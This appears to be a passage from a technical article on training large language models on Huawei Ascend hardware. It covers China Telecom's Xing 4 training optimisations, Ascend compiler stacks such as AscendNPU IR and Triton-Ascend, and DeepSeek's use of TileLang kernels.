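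The engineers compared two versions of the 285-billion-parameter model:

| | Deeper version | Wider version (chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 60 | 45 |
| Width of each expert | 1,536 | 2,048 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 256 |
| Routed experts used per token | 6 | 8 |

The two versions have almost the same number of expert parameters, since 60 × 1,536 and 45 × 2,048 both equal 92,160. Each token passes through about 29% more expert parameters in the wider version, counting the one expert that every token uses. But that version has a quarter fewer attention layers, so its total active parameter count is similar.

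The wider version raised training throughput by about 10%. *TeleChat to Xing4* also states that the change preserved the model's quality, but gives no comparison of losses or test scores. The engineers had to choose the wider design before training because no graph compiler can replace 60 layers with 45 wider ones. The change also ties the architecture to the chip, because the best depth might be different on a chip with stronger vector units, even if the same source code ran on both.

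### Training without a pipeline

China Telecom measured its changes to the training software on a separate cluster of 1,024 NPUs. Each step processed 16 sequences of 262,144 tokens, far longer than the 4,096 tokens common in pre-training experiments.

| Configuration on 1,024 NPUs | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| Four pipeline stages, basic schedule | 36.4 |
| Four pipeline stages, interleaved schedule | 34.2 |
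| Hybrid sharding, no pipeline | 31.8 |
| Hybrid sharding with owner-based Muon | 28.9 |
| Hybrid sharding, owner-based Muon and selective recomputation | 26.9 |
| Hybrid sharding, owner-based Muon and layer-wise indexer backward | 24.5 |

Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different sets of chips, called stages, and passes small parts of the batch (micro-batches) from one stage to the next. The last stage is idle until the first micro-batch arrives, and stages are idle again at the end. With p stages and m micro-batches, the basic schedule leaves each stage idle for (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1) of the time. For four stages and eight micro-batches, this is 3 ÷ 11, or about 27%. Interleaving gives each stage several smaller groups of layers, which reduces the idle time but does not eliminate it.

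A pipeline saves memory because no chip has to hold the whole model. Hybrid sharding saves memory by dividing each layer's parameters among chips, which HyperParallel does within a SuperPoD, a group of many Ascend chips that Huawei connects by fast links. Connections between SuperPoDs have about a tenth of the bandwidth of those links. Just before a layer runs, the chips exchange their pieces to assemble the full parameters, and afterwards they free the memory. Each SuperPoD has its own copy of the model, so only gradients have to cross the slower connections.

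During the backward pass, the chips can compute one layer while fetching parameters for the next and combining gradients from the previous one. The slower exchange between SuperPoDs continues in the background until the end of the pass. HyperParallel also avoids the copying that PyTorch's sharding library does when it packs many parameters into one buffer before each transfer and unpacks them afterwards. HyperParallel sends each parameter separately, because the links within a SuperPoD are fast enough to handle many smaller transfers efficiently.

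Removing the pipeline cut the step from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds, which made throughput 14.5% higher than before and 7.5% higher than with the interleaved schedule. The abstract of *TeleChat to Xing4* gives a gain of 16.1%, but no measurement in the report matches it. If idle time had been 27% of the original step and had disappeared without adding other delays, the step would have taken about 26.5 seconds. Hybrid sharding probably offset about half of the potential gain, partly through its own communication.

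The next improvement concerned Muon, the optimiser that updates the model's weight matrices. Muon repeatedly applies a formula of the following form to each update matrix X, with constants a, b and c:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

The product XXᵀ combines every row of X with every other row, so a chip that holds only part of the matrix cannot do the calculation alone. In the simple version, every chip with a piece collected the whole matrix, ran the same calculation and kept only its own part of the result. In owner-based Muon, one chip runs the calculation for each matrix and sends the other chips their parts of the result. Different chips own different matrices, which spreads the load. This reduced the step to 28.9 seconds.

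Selective recomputation decides, operator by operator, which intermediate results to keep for the backward pass and which to compute again. China Telecom's engineers measured how long each operator takes (tᵢ) and how much memory its output needs (mᵢ). They then chose which outputs to keep so as to save the most time within the available memory M:

maximise Σ xᵢtᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢmᵢ ≤ M, where xᵢ is 1 if the chip keeps the output and 0 if it does not.

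In one profiled layer, keeping the LightningIndexer kernel's output would use 48 MiB of memory and save 21.51 milliseconds, while keeping the sparse attention kernel's output would use 516 MiB and save only 13.47 milliseconds. A single rule for the whole layer could not treat the two outputs differently. Selective recomputation reduced the training step from 28.9 to 26.9 seconds.

In the model's sparse attention, a small network called LightningIndexer selects the earlier tokens that matter most, because comparing every token with all earlier ones takes a lot of computation in long texts. The indexer has its own training loss, and the chip normally keeps the data for this loss until the main backward pass reaches the layer. With layer-wise indexer backward, the chip computes the indexer's gradients during the forward pass and can release much of that data early. This cut the time per step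 from 28.9 to 24.5 seconds, the largest gain from a single change.

China Telecom measured selective recomputation and layer-wise indexer backward separately, each against the 28.9-second configuration. The two time savings probably overlap, because layer-wise indexer backward also stops the chip from recomputing the indexer and its loss. Those were the two slowest kernels in the profiled layer, taking 59.8 of its 115.1 milliseconds.

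*TeleChat to Xing4* gives no MFU, but its profiling times allow a rough estimate. A 24.5-second step corresponds to about 171,000 tokens per second, or about 17 TFLOP/s per NPU at 6 operations per active parameter per token. Sun and colleagues use a peak of about 353 TFLOP/s for each of the Ascend 910C's two dies, so the estimate is about 5% of peak if "NPU" means one die here. This estimate leaves out the arithmetic of attention and the indexer, which together took nearly two-thirds of the forward time in the profiled layer, so it is not comparable with MFU figures for short sequences.

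### The production run

For the run on 8,192 cards, China Telecom gives no absolute throughput either, only relative gains. To get one of them, the engineers reserved particular CPU cores for each training process and moved system services to other cores. This raised throughput by 1 to 2% on a 512-card cluster and by 5 to 10% on 8,192 cards. The gain was larger on 8,192 cards because one slow server can hold up the rest, as in Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE run.

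The CPU settings for Xing 4 reserve cores for threads of PyNative, MindSpore's eager mode, which suggests that much of the training ran without whole-graph compilation. If so, even a flagship MindSpore run did not depend on the feature Huawei designed the framework around. Sink scheduling, which launches a whole compiled graph at once, would have made the chips less dependent on the CPUs.

Eager mode probably added little delay most of the time. The profiled layer launched 150 compute kernels, which ran for an average of 0.77 milliseconds each, usually long enough for the CPU to prepare the next one. Five types of kernel accounted for 83% of the time, including sparse attention and two that combine matrix multiplication with communication between chips. Much of the speed depended on a few specialised kernels, as it does for transformers on Nvidia hardware.

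The state-run newspaper Global Times reported that optimising the training system and adapting the model to Ascend had raised end-to-end throughput by 15 to 30%, but did not give the starting point. China Telecom livestreamed the status of more than 8,000 cards for three days in late November 2026 and released Xing4.1-Preview in early December. Citing other media, Global Times wrote that the developers had used MindSpore from pre-training through to inference. According to the technical report, however, Xing 4 generates its answers during reinforcement learning with SGLang, an inference engine built on PyTorch.

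### A 505-billion-parameter test on PyTorch

Absolute figures are missing for Xing 4, but Sun and colleagues report them for a different model and framework. They trained a 505-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 384 Ascend 910C cards with 4,096-token sequences, using HyperParallel's sharding with PyTorch 2.6 and torch_npu. Over 21 steps, the cluster processed 421,000 tokens per second at an MFU of 19.1%. They had no other system to compare it with, so the test shows that the software works at this size but not how much HyperParallel speeds up training.

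The MFU also depends on the assumed peak. Two dies at 353 TFLOP/s give each card a peak of 706 TFLOP/s. With the 800 TFLOP/s figure from Tarasov and colleagues, the MFU would be about 17%.

The chips spent 65.1% of each step computing and 31.4% waiting for communication. Communication for HyperParallel's sharding took only 2.9% of the step, while sending tokens to their experts took 19.5% and the optimiser's communication took 7.8%. The chips also recomputed 47 of the 51 layers, work that MFU normally does not count.

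A dense model with about 7 billion parameters reached 48.0% on 64 of the same cards. It had no experts to send tokens to and did not need recomputation. For this model, Sun and colleagues did compare HyperParallel with a version that used Megatron, Nvidia's training library. The Megatron version reached 35.7%, and HyperParallel took 25.5% less time per step. The researchers ran each system only once, and some settings differed, but the gain held over 900 steps.

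### A kernel fused by hand

Xing 4 also uses a variant of hyper-connections, which replace a transformer's single running state with several parallel streams and learn how to mix them. *cmHC* (2026) introduces this variant, which uses four streams. The mixing matrices are tiny but the streams are wide, so a direct implementation launches many small operators and repeatedly reads the same data from memory.

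China Telecom and Huawei engineers, working with two universities, wrote fused kernels for these steps in Ascend C. One of them, called Pre, computes the mixing coefficients and combines the four streams into the input for the next part of the layer. They compared it with the same calculation built from MindSpore's basic operators:

| Width of each stream | Forward, MindSpore operators | Forward, fused kernel | Forward speedup | Backward speedup |
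|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,525 µs | 314 µs | 4.85× | 4.90× |
| 3,584 | 2,607 µs | 567 µs | 4.59× | 4.33× |
| 7,168 | 5,326 µs | 1,253 µs | 4.25× | 3.16× |

These figures apply to one operator, and the effect on a whole training step would be much smaller.

They also do not show how well MindSpore's compiler fuses operators. *cmHC* describes the MindSpore version as unfused and does not give its execution mode or jit_level, so automatic fusion was probably off, as it is by default. A fairer test of the compiler would run the same operators with jit_level set to O1.

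Automatic fusion could probably recover part of the difference, because many of the steps are element-by-element operations and sums. Other parts would be harder to generate automatically. Within one kernel, the vector cores convert the input, the cube cores multiply it by a weight matrix, the vector cores turn the result into coefficients, and the cube cores use these to build the mixing matrix. The engineers synchronised these stages by hand. They also used different memory layouts for small and large inputs, because rearranging a small input takes more time than it saves.

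## AscendNPU IR and Triton-Ascend: Huawei's use of MLIR

The engineers who wrote Xing 4's fused kernel had to synchronise its cube and vector stages by hand. AscendNPU IR, Huawei's MLIR-based compiler, can do this automatically. It compiles single kernels, whereas GE compiles whole models. Most of its input comes from languages for describing calculations on tiles, mainly Triton. The Ascend version of TileLang and FlagTree, a Triton-based compiler for several makers' chips, also use it.

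### The dialects and the tools

AscendNPU IR has three main dialects. One of them, HFusion, includes every operation in Linalg, MLIR's general dialect for calculations on tensors, and adds others, such as interleaving two tensors. According to AscendNPU IR's *Architecture design*, most of the work at this level does not depend on the details of the hardware. The compiler simplifies expressions, replaces unsuitable number formats, breaks complex operations into simpler ones and fuses neighbouring operations. HFusion keeps each operation under a name, such as "cast" or "select", because its purpose would be harder to recognise if it were written as a loop.

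HIVM describes the hardware. It has operations for the cube and vector units, for transfers between memories and for the flags that synchronise them. These operations accept blocks of any size, so the compiler can set the parameters of individual instructions later. Huawei's documentation expands the name both as "Hybrid ISA Virtual Machine" and as "Huawei Intermediate Virtual Machine".

HACC separates the code that runs on the host CPU from the code that runs on the accelerator. A kernel needs some host code, for example to work out tile sizes before it launches.

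Two tools do the compiling. The first, bishengir-compile, lowers an MLIR program to another MLIR program that is closer to the hardware. The second, hivmc, translates the result into LLVM IR, the low-level format of the LLVM compiler project, then optimises it and writes the binary. Tarasov and colleagues call this last part of the chain the BiSheng compiler.

Different languages can enter the compilation chain at different levels. AscendNPU IR's *IR Interface Overview* lists the HFusion stage as off by default and the HIVM stage as on. TileLang's kernels, which already describe the hardware in some detail, go straight to HIVM.

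### A matrix multiplication with a bias and an activation

Tarasov and colleagues follow one small kernel through every level. It multiplies two 16×16 matrices of 16-bit numbers, scales the product by a constant, adds another constant as a bias and applies ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. They compile it for the Ascend 950. The process for the 910 is similar, but some stages differ.

| Stage | Matrix multiplication | Addition of the bias |
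|---|---|---|
| Output of Triton-Ascend | linalg.matmul | arith.addf on a 16×16 tensor |
| HFusion | linalg.matmul | linalg.elemwise_binary (add) |
| HIVM | hivm.hir.mmadL1 | hivm.hir.vadd |
| After the split | Part of the cube function | Part of the vector function, 8 rows per vector core |
| After vectorisation | Unchanged | arith.addf on vectors of 64 numbers |

The activation, ReLU, needs the most code. It takes the maximum of each number and zero. If one of the two values is NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0 ÷ 0), Triton's version of the maximum returns the other value, but the version that the compiler uses on the vector unit returns NaN. HFusion therefore replaces the single operation with 19, most of which check for NaNs by their bit pattern. Later stages merge many of these. The final program also appears to check the constant zero for NaN, which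 is unnecessary, but only once.

In HIVM, the compiler makes data movement explicit. It turns general copy operations into loads and adds an operation called fixpipe, which moves the product out of the cube unit's output buffer and rearranges it from the cube's tiled layout into ordinary rows. It then labels operations as cube or vector work and adds a flag wherever data passes between the two groups. Here the cube core sets the flag after fixpipe, and the vector cores wait for it before they start scaling.

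Then the compiler splits the kernel into two functions. The cube function contains the two loads, the multiplication and fixpipe. The vector function contains the scaling, the bias, the activation and the final store. Each cube core has two vector cores, so the compiler also divides the 16 rows between them, and fixpipe sends 8 to each.

To produce vector instructions, the compiler converts the HIVM vector operations back into Linalg, one level up, because MLIR already has tools for merging Linalg operations and turning them into vector code. Tarasov and colleagues compare the whole process to a roller coaster. The compiler puts the scaling and the bias in one loop and most of the activation in another. Each vector holds 64 numbers of 32 bits, but the rows in this example have only 16, so three-quarters of each vector is unused, though wider tiles would fill it.

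The compiler next replaces tensors with memory addresses. Each input matrix takes 16 × 16 × 2 = 512 bytes, so the first starts at byte 0 of the cube core's input buffer and the second at byte 512. Each vector core receives 8 × 16 × 4 = 512 bytes of the product. Its function uses six blocks of this size, but the compiler fits them into the space of four by writing some results over data the function no longer needs. For example, the scaled product overwrites the original.

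Finally, the compiler adds flags between the units inside each core, because Fixpipe has to wait for the multiplication to finish and the store has to wait for the vector calculations. The Triton programmer doesn't write any of these flags, transfers or addresses.

### Passing data between cores on the Ascend 910

On the Ascend 950, fixpipe can write directly into a vector core's buffer, but on the 910 series it writes to global memory, and the vector core has to load the data from there. AscendNPU IR's *Cube–Vector optimization overview* describes the additional steps for Atlas A2 and A3 systems, which use 910 chips.

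The compiler adds the missing load and reserves a workspace in global memory for the product. The host has to allocate this workspace before the launch, so the compiler generates a host function that calculates its size. If a kernel passes several intermediate results between cores, the compiler gives each one a position in the workspace and reuses that space once the kernel no longer needs the result.

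Some kernels can avoid the exchange. As a result leaves the cube core, Fixpipe can convert its number format, apply ReLU and store it. The cube core can also add a bias that is the same for every row by using it as the starting value of the multiplication. A matrix multiplication followed only by these steps may not need the vector cores.

But the compiler can merge only format conversion, ReLU and the store into fixpipe. The kernel above does not qualify because it scales the product before applying ReLU. GELU and SiLU, the activation functions common in language models, also need the vector cores. On a 910, the feed-forward part of most transformer layers therefore still sends its intermediate results through global memory, even with an automatic compiler.

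### Keeping both units busy

Splitting a kernel between the cube and vector cores does not make it fast if only one type of core runs at a time. An attention kernel, for example, repeats four steps for each block of keys, and each step depends on the one before it. The cube core multiplies queries by keys, the vector cores turn the scores into weights, the cube core multiplies the weights by the values, and the vector cores add the result to a running total.

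AscendNPU IR's *Cube–Vector software pipelining* explains how the compiler overlaps work on the cube and vector cores. The compiler groups several rounds of the loop and gives each of the four steps its own inner loop. With three rounds, the cube core calculates three blocks of scores in a row, and the vector cores can process the first block while the cube core works on the second. If each side needed 5 microseconds per block, each block would take 10 microseconds if they took turns and close to 5 with perfect overlap.

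This requires room for several copies of the intermediate results (two by default), so larger blocks may no longer fit into the vector cores' buffers. Synchronisation also takes time, and AscendNPU IR's *Tile Cube and Vector Loop* describes a separate step that makes the cores synchronise less often.

Some loops do not allow the overlap. The compiler has nothing to run early if each round needs the previous round's final result to start, and consists of a vector calculation, then work on the cube core, then another vector calculation. The compiler also leaves a loop unchanged if one of its branches or inner loops mixes cube and vector work. In such cases, the programmer has to reorganise the algorithm.

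### How Triton-Ascend translates a kernel

Triton-Ascend keeps Triton's language and its first IR, then translates the kernel into Linalg and other general MLIR dialects. Memory access is the difficult part, because a Triton kernel usually calculates a separate address for every number in a block, while an efficient transfer on Ascend needs a starting point, a block size and the distance between rows. In Tarasov and colleagues' example, Triton-Ascend produces this description for each matrix. Meta had the same problem with its Triton compiler for MTIA.

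Scattered addresses have no such description, so the scalar unit may have to fetch numbers one at a time. In one example, Triton-Ascend's development guide takes a kernel that picks numbers from a table using a list of positions, and recommends first loading the entire table into on-chip memory and picking the numbers there. This works only if the table fits in that memory. Transfers into the vector core took 0.686 microseconds (0.8% of the running time) in the original version and 1.041 microseconds (6.6%) in the new one. These figures imply that the total time fell from about 86 to 16 microseconds.

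A programmer can also hide a regular pattern from the compiler by describing it badly. *Migrating Triton Operators from GPUs* gives the example of an array with 1,024 rows of 32 numbers. The original kernel treats the array as one-dimensional and reads every 32nd number. The corrected version treats it as two-dimensional and reads whole rows, which are contiguous in memory.

Short rows need more padding in kernels that use both kinds of core, because each row must fill a multiple of 512 bytes, compared with 32 in a kernel that uses only vector cores. A block of 2,048 rows with three 16-bit numbers each contains 12 KB. Padding every row to 512 bytes increases this to 1 MB, more than five times the size of a vector core's buffer. The development guide's solution is to load the block as one long row of 6,144 numbers and rearrange it with a series of transposes that avoid the padding.

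If a kernel would start far more instances than the chip has cores, the developer can set the environment variable TRITON_ALL_BLOCKS_PARALLEL. Triton-Ascend then starts fewer instances and has each one process several blocks. This is safe only if the blocks can run in any order. Triton-Ascend's *NPU High-Performance Programming Guide* recommends the setting for kernels ported from GPUs.

When a kernel is slow for no obvious reason, a developer can save the translated file, run bishengir-compile on it and print the HIVM code. If that code has scalar operations where the source works on whole blocks, they point to the problem. This is a practical benefit of open access to the compiler's middle stages, but the developer has to read the compiler's own IR.

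Support for the Triton language itself has improved quickly. According to its project page, Triton-Ascend covered 85% of Triton's Python functions in June 2025 but handled only contiguous memory access. Support for non-contiguous access and for important kernels from the inference engines vLLM and SGLang followed in September. According to the January 2026 notes for version 3.2.0, all Triton operations work. This claim concerns functional portability rather than speed, and most of the slow kernels described above do compile and give correct results.

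### Extensions that exist only on Ascend

Huawei has also added functions that let programmers control the hardware more directly. One pair of functions cuts the result of a matrix multiplication into pieces and assigns them to the two vector cores. The example in Triton-Ascend's guide to fused kernels divides the result into two halves, applies an activation function to each and converts them to 16-bit numbers. The compiler can divide the result in a similar way itself, but programmers can choose smaller pieces, which can prevent the buffer from overflowing. Another function, scatter_ub_to_out, writes data from a vector core's buffer to scattered positions in global memory.

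Other extensions concern autotuning, in which Triton runs a kernel with several settings and keeps the fastest. On a GPU, the settings typically include the block size. Triton-Ascend's *Development Differences Between Ascend and GPUs* lists further options that control AscendNPU IR, such as whether to load one block while computing another (double buffering) and how many pieces to cut the cube and vector work into. Three block sizes, three ways to cut the cube work, three ways to cut the vector work and double buffering on or off give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 versions to compile and time. A decorator called max_autotune generates these combinations automatically.

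The extra search adds little time to a long training run, because Triton-Ascend saves the best setting for later calls. The new functions have a bigger drawback because standard Triton does not include them, so a kernel that uses them needs a second version to run on an Nvidia GPU. The fastest MTIA kernels, which also kept Triton's syntax, had the same limitation.

### The route from PyTorch

A developer can use AscendNPU IR without writing any Triton. In the chain Tarasov and colleagues present, torch.compile passes the model to a version of TorchInductor that Huawei has adapted to the chip. TorchInductor generates fused Triton kernels, Triton-Ascend translates them, and AscendNPU IR and BiSheng compile the result.

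A second route bypasses Triton. The open-source Torch-MLIR project translates PyTorch operations into MLIR, and AscendNPU IR can convert the most important operations directly to HFusion. This route is off by default. According to Huawei's architecture guide, the company plans to extend the route's coverage over time.

Neither route has become the standard for training. For example, torchtitan-npu compiles through AutoFuse and Ascend C instead of Triton. In training, AscendNPU IR probably matters more at present for handwritten Triton kernels than for code that PyTorch generates.

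### Triton-Ascend compared with Ascend C

Ascend C, which is based on C++, is the usual choice for a kernel that has to be as fast as possible. A typical kernel copies data in, processes it and copies the result out, and the programmer manages the buffers and queues that connect these stages. A group called compiler-team-ru is working on a Python interface that would hide the queues and insert synchronization flags automatically. The group says the flags are difficult to get right because the compiler has to work out which step of a loop produces the data that another step uses. It was still checking whether its method is correct on every version of the hardware.

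There are few published speed comparisons between Triton-Ascend and Ascend C. Huawei has one on Triton-Ascend's project page, for grouped matrix multiplication on the Ascend 950 series. This operator multiplies many pairs of matrices at once and is useful in mixture-of-experts layers. Huawei's chart shows the Ascend C kernel's time divided by the Triton kernel's, so a value above 1 means Triton is faster. The accompanying text doesn't include the matrix shapes or the CANN version used in the test. Huawei last updated the chart in March 2026, a month before it released Triton-Ascend 3.2.1 with CANN 9.0.0.

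Even with those details, a result on the 950 would be weak evidence about the 910, on which developers have trained the large models discussed so far. Grouped matrix multiplication also runs mostly on the cube unit. A kernel that exchanges more data between the cores, such as attention, would be a harder test for the compiler.

In the *SLAI T-Rex* project, rewriting a generic Triton kernel in Ascend C roughly doubled its speed. Huawei's AI agent achieved a larger average speedup on different kernels by rewriting them within Triton. The results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that adapting a Triton kernel to the chip can improve speed as much as rewriting it in Ascend C.

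### What Huawei has opened

Huawei published the source code of Triton-Ascend on May 20, 2025, under the permissive MIT licence. The first official release, 3.2.0, followed in January 2026, and 3.2.1 on April 30. The project has since moved to triton-lang, the GitHub organisation that also hosts Triton. AscendNPU IR is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to its repository's front page, *AscendNPU-IR*. It was already open source when Tarasov and colleagues presented it in April 2026.

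The BiSheng back end was still closed at that time. Huawei distributes it with CANN as a compiled program. Tarasov and colleagues announced that parts of the version for the Ascend 950 would soon become open source. hivmc seems to belong to the closed part, since AscendNPU IR's description of the repository lists bishengir-compile among the tools but not hivmc. Outside developers can therefore change how the compiler fuses operations, splits kernels and plans memory, but only Huawei can change how it chooses and orders the final machine instructions or fix faults at that level.

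Huawei also maintains its own changes to the open-source projects it builds on. It keeps most additions to MLIR in separate directories so that it can adopt new versions more easily. It keeps the changes it cannot separate as patches to LLVM, whose source code includes MLIR, and to Torch-MLIR. Each patch has its own description so that Huawei can offer the changes to the MLIR community later. Triton-Ascend has an additional LLVM patch. Its installation guide, *安装指南*, tells anyone who builds LLVM themselves to download one exact version of the source and apply the patch.

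Triton-Ascend lags behind standard Triton. Version 3.2.1 is still based on Triton 3.2, and Huawei planned to move to Triton 3.5 during 2026. Until then, a GPU kernel that relies on newer features may need changes before it compiles. Each release also requires a matching version of CANN. Installing version 3.2.1 overwrites standard Triton's files, so a team testing the same kernels on Nvidia and Ascend chips needs a separate Python environment for each.

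## From TVM to TileLang: Huawei's early kernel generators and DeepSeek's kernels

Huawei built two of its tools for Ascend, the Tensor Boost Engine (TBE) and AKG, on TVM before it built compilers on MLIR. TVM separates the tensor expression that defines a calculation from the schedule that sets how it runs. Huawei has since moved most new development to Ascend C and MLIR. TVM is now used on Ascend mainly through TileLang, the kernel language that DeepSeek uses for most of the operators in its V4 training runs.

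### The Tensor Boost Engine

A developer who needed an operator that CANN lacked could write it in Python with TBE. For simple operators, TBE had a small language based on TVM's tensor expressions. The developer described only the calculation, for example multiplying every number by a constant and replacing negative results with zero. TBE determined how many numbers to load at once and how to divide the work among the cores. This suited element-by-element operations and sums, for which TBE had ready-made scheduling rules.

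For anything less regular, developers used TBE's lower-level interface, TIK (Tensor Iterator Kernel). They reserved the on-chip buffers, wrote each transfer and chose the vector instructions themselves. Huawei also wrote many of CANN's own operators with TBE.

Ascend C has replaced TBE for new operators. It grew out of TIK, the hand-controlled half of TBE, and Huawei first called it TIK C++. Ascend C does not include the half based on tensor expressions. Automatic scheduling came back later in AutoFuse, which generates Ascend C code.

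### AKG's steps on a small loop nest

AKG (Automatic Kernel Generator) tried to remove the hand-written schedule altogether. Zhao, Li and colleagues presented it in *AKG*, a paper at the programming-languages conference PLDI in 2021. It takes TVM's tensor expressions as input but works out the schedule with polyhedral transformations, a mathematical method for reordering loops. An invented example with two loops shows the steps:

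```
for i = 0 to 4097:  T[i] = A[i] + b
for i = 0 to 4095:  C[i] = T[i] + T[i+1] + T[i+2]
```

AKG first represents every execution of a statement as a point with whole-number coordinates. The loop limits enclose these points in a polyhedron, the shape that gives the method its name. AKG also records which points depend on which others. Here, C[i] depends on three values of T.

These dependences determine which new orders are legal. Simply merging the two loops would be wrong because C[0] depends on T[2], which the merged loop would not have computed yet.

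AKG therefore starts from the output. Suppose it cuts C into four tiles of 1,024 numbers. Working backwards through the dependences, it finds that the first tile needs T[0] to T[1025] and the second needs T[1024] to T[2049]. Each tile of C needs 1,026 values of T, and AKG can fuse the two loops within each tile. Neighbouring tiles both need two of the same values, and each computes its own copy. This takes six extra additions over the whole array, but it makes the tiles independent, so they can run on different cores.

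AKG next places the data. With 16-bit numbers, the piece of T for one tile takes 2,052 bytes, so it fits easily in a vector core's buffer. Two separate kernels would have written all 4,098 values of T to main memory and read them back. AKG then generates the vector instructions, the transfers and the synchronisation between units, and an auto-tuner tries other tile sizes. For operators that include a matrix multiplication or a convolution, AKG also has to divide the statements between the cube and vector units.

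Zhao and colleagues reported better performance than both manual schedules and the vendor's libraries in tests that ranged from single operators to complete networks. They used the original Ascend 910, whose cube unit could pass data straight to the vector unit. On later 910 chips, that data has to go through global memory, which makes fusion difficult, so the tests don't show what performance to expect there. Hand-written kernels were also still needed several years later, when China Telecom and Huawei engineers fused Xing 4's hyper-connection steps by hand in Ascend C.

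AKG survives as the kernel generator for MindSpore's O1 setting, and its developers have added a version based on MLIR.

### What a TileLang programmer writes

TileLang started at Peking University, with contributors from Microsoft Research and Imperial College London. In TileLang, the programmer makes the most important scheduling choices and can leave the others to the compiler, whereas AKG's compiler searches for the whole schedule.

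*TileLang* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) separates a program's data flow from how the chip executes it. The programmer describes the data flow with operations on tiles, such as copying, multiplying and summing them, and specifies which on-chip memory each tile occupies. Short annotations control the execution, for instance by running a loop in parallel or overlapping data transfers with arithmetic. Triton programmers also work with tiles, but Triton's compiler chooses the memory layout and gives them less control over the overlap.

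The paper's example multiplies two matrices of 1,024 × 1,024 numbers on an Nvidia GPU. The kernel computes the result in tiles of 128 × 128, so the GPU runs 64 program instances, one per tile. Each instance reserves shared memory for a piece of each input and register space for its tile. In each of 32 rounds, it copies in a 128 × 32 piece of the first matrix and a 32 × 128 piece of the second, multiplies them, and adds the product to the tile.

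The program contains no instructions for individual threads. The compiler assigns data to threads and memory positions using a method Wang and colleagues call layout inference. Here it divides the 16,384 running totals among 128 threads, 128 each. It also generates asynchronous copies from a single annotation on the loop, so the GPU fetches the next pieces while it multiplies the current ones.

TileLang parses the Python code, converts it into TVM's IR and optimises it there. It then generates CUDA code for Nvidia, HIP code for AMD or LLVM IR. On Nvidia chips, it takes the tile multiplication from CUTLASS, Nvidia's library of matrix-multiplication code, rather than generating it. A new chip needs its own version of that operation before even this short example can run.

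### Two routes to Ascend

The Ascend version of TileLang can compile a kernel either through Ascend C and PTO or through AscendNPU IR, according to the project's main page, tile-ai's *TileLang-Ascend*.

In *pto-kernels*, huawei-csl describes PTO (Parallel Tile Operation) as a virtual instruction set, whose instructions do not correspond directly to those of one chip. Each instruction handles a whole tile, and Huawei supplies the code that carries it out. The *pto-isa* repository offers these operations across Ascend platforms, so PTO can hide some differences between Ascend generations but not those between Ascend and Nvidia.

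AscendNPU IR's *TileLang Integration* shows the MLIR route with a kernel that adds two vectors of 4,096 numbers. The kernel reserves three 16 KB blocks in the vector core's buffer, copies in the inputs, adds them and copies out the result. In the translated program, the addition is a single HIVM operation, and the reserved blocks and copies are still recognisable. The programmer has already described the data movement, so the compiler has to infer little about it.

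The code examples for the two routes differ, however. The MLIR example calls npuir_add, while the Ascend C examples use tile.add or an ordinary addition inside a parallel loop. A programmer who switches routes may have to edit the kernel, even on the same chip.

### One matrix multiplication on two chips

tile-ai gives two versions of a matrix multiplication for Ascend, a simple one and a fast one. The table compares them with the GPU kernel from Wang and colleagues:

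| | Nvidia | Ascend, simple | Ascend, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tiles | Shared memory | Cube core's 512 KB buffer | The same buffer, then the two small input buffers |
| Running totals | Registers, spread over the threads | Cube core's output buffer | Cube core's output buffer |
| Program instances | One per output tile | One per output tile | 20, each looping over many tiles |
| Coordination of copying and multiplying | One annotation | A barrier before and after every multiplication | 24 commands that set or wait for flags |

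All three versions copy tiles, multiply them and copy out the result, so a programmer who knows one can follow the others. The simple Ascend kernel is barely longer than the GPU kernel, but its barriers make the units run one at a time, so the cube unit is idle during every copy.

The fast version keeps several copies of each buffer so that the chip can fill one while it reads another. Some settings are specific to one configuration. One line sets the kernel to use 20 cube cores, so a chip with 24 would leave four idle. Another line releases a buffer after its fourth sub-block, which is correct only if the programmer has cut each block into exactly four.

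Attention differs more, because tile-ai's example for the Ascend 910 has to pass the scores from the cube core to the vector cores through a workspace in global memory, while a fused GPU kernel can keep them in registers.

TileLang-Ascend can now automate much of this. In Developer mode, the compiler separates cube work from vector work and inserts the flags, while in Expert mode the programmer does both. Another option plans the buffers, which removes the need for a handwritten list of addresses. One sparse attention kernel originally had 21 of these, several deliberately overlapping to save space. The compiler can also overlap cube and vector work within a loop, but such loops cannot be nested.

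These features narrow the gap in effort between programming the two chips, but GPU source still needs changes to run on Ascend, since the code in the examples uses Ascend-specific memories or options.

### DeepSeek's reasons for using TileLang

DeepSeek released its experimental model V3.2-Exp in late September 2025 with kernels in both TileLang and CUDA. Tom's Hardware reported that the company recommended the TileLang versions for prototyping. Researchers can quickly change the short TileLang kernel and check it against the CUDA version. A team with a different chip can also use the TileLang kernel as a readable description of the calculation, though it may have to redo the scheduling.

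By the time of V4, TileLang had moved from prototypes into training. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's architecture would have produced hundreds of small PyTorch operators, most of which DeepSeek's engineers replaced with fused kernels written in TileLang. They did by hand the fusion that a graph compiler tries to do automatically, but TileLang made each kernel easier to write. It also let them test new forms of attention and later tune the same code for production.

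Their additions to TileLang deal with three problems. One is the time the CPU spends on work before each kernel launch, such as checking the shapes and number formats of the inputs. In Python, these checks took tens or hundreds of microseconds, longer than many small kernels take to run. TileLang now uses part of TVM to generate compiled code for the checks from the same source as the kernel, and they take less than a microsecond. The host CPU often limits the speed of programs on Ascend too, so the same technique should be valuable there.

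The compiler also has to prove facts about memory addresses before it can optimise safely. Suppose a matrix has n columns and a kernel loads eight numbers at a time, starting at position i × n + 8j. If n is always a multiple of 8, so is every starting position, but the compiler has to prove this without knowing the values of i, j or n. DeepSeek connected TileLang to Z3, a program that proves or refutes such statements. Z3 adds a few seconds to compilation and helps the compiler use vector instructions and decide where to put synchronisation barriers.

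The third problem is reproducibility. Computers round after every floating-point addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. TileLang's compiler turns off approximate arithmetic by default, and programmers can specify the memory layout and therefore the order of the additions. *DeepSeek-V4* describes using these features to make TileLang kernels match hand-written CUDA kernels bit for bit. Matching results between an Nvidia GPU and an Ascend chip would be harder, because their matrix units may add the products in different orders.

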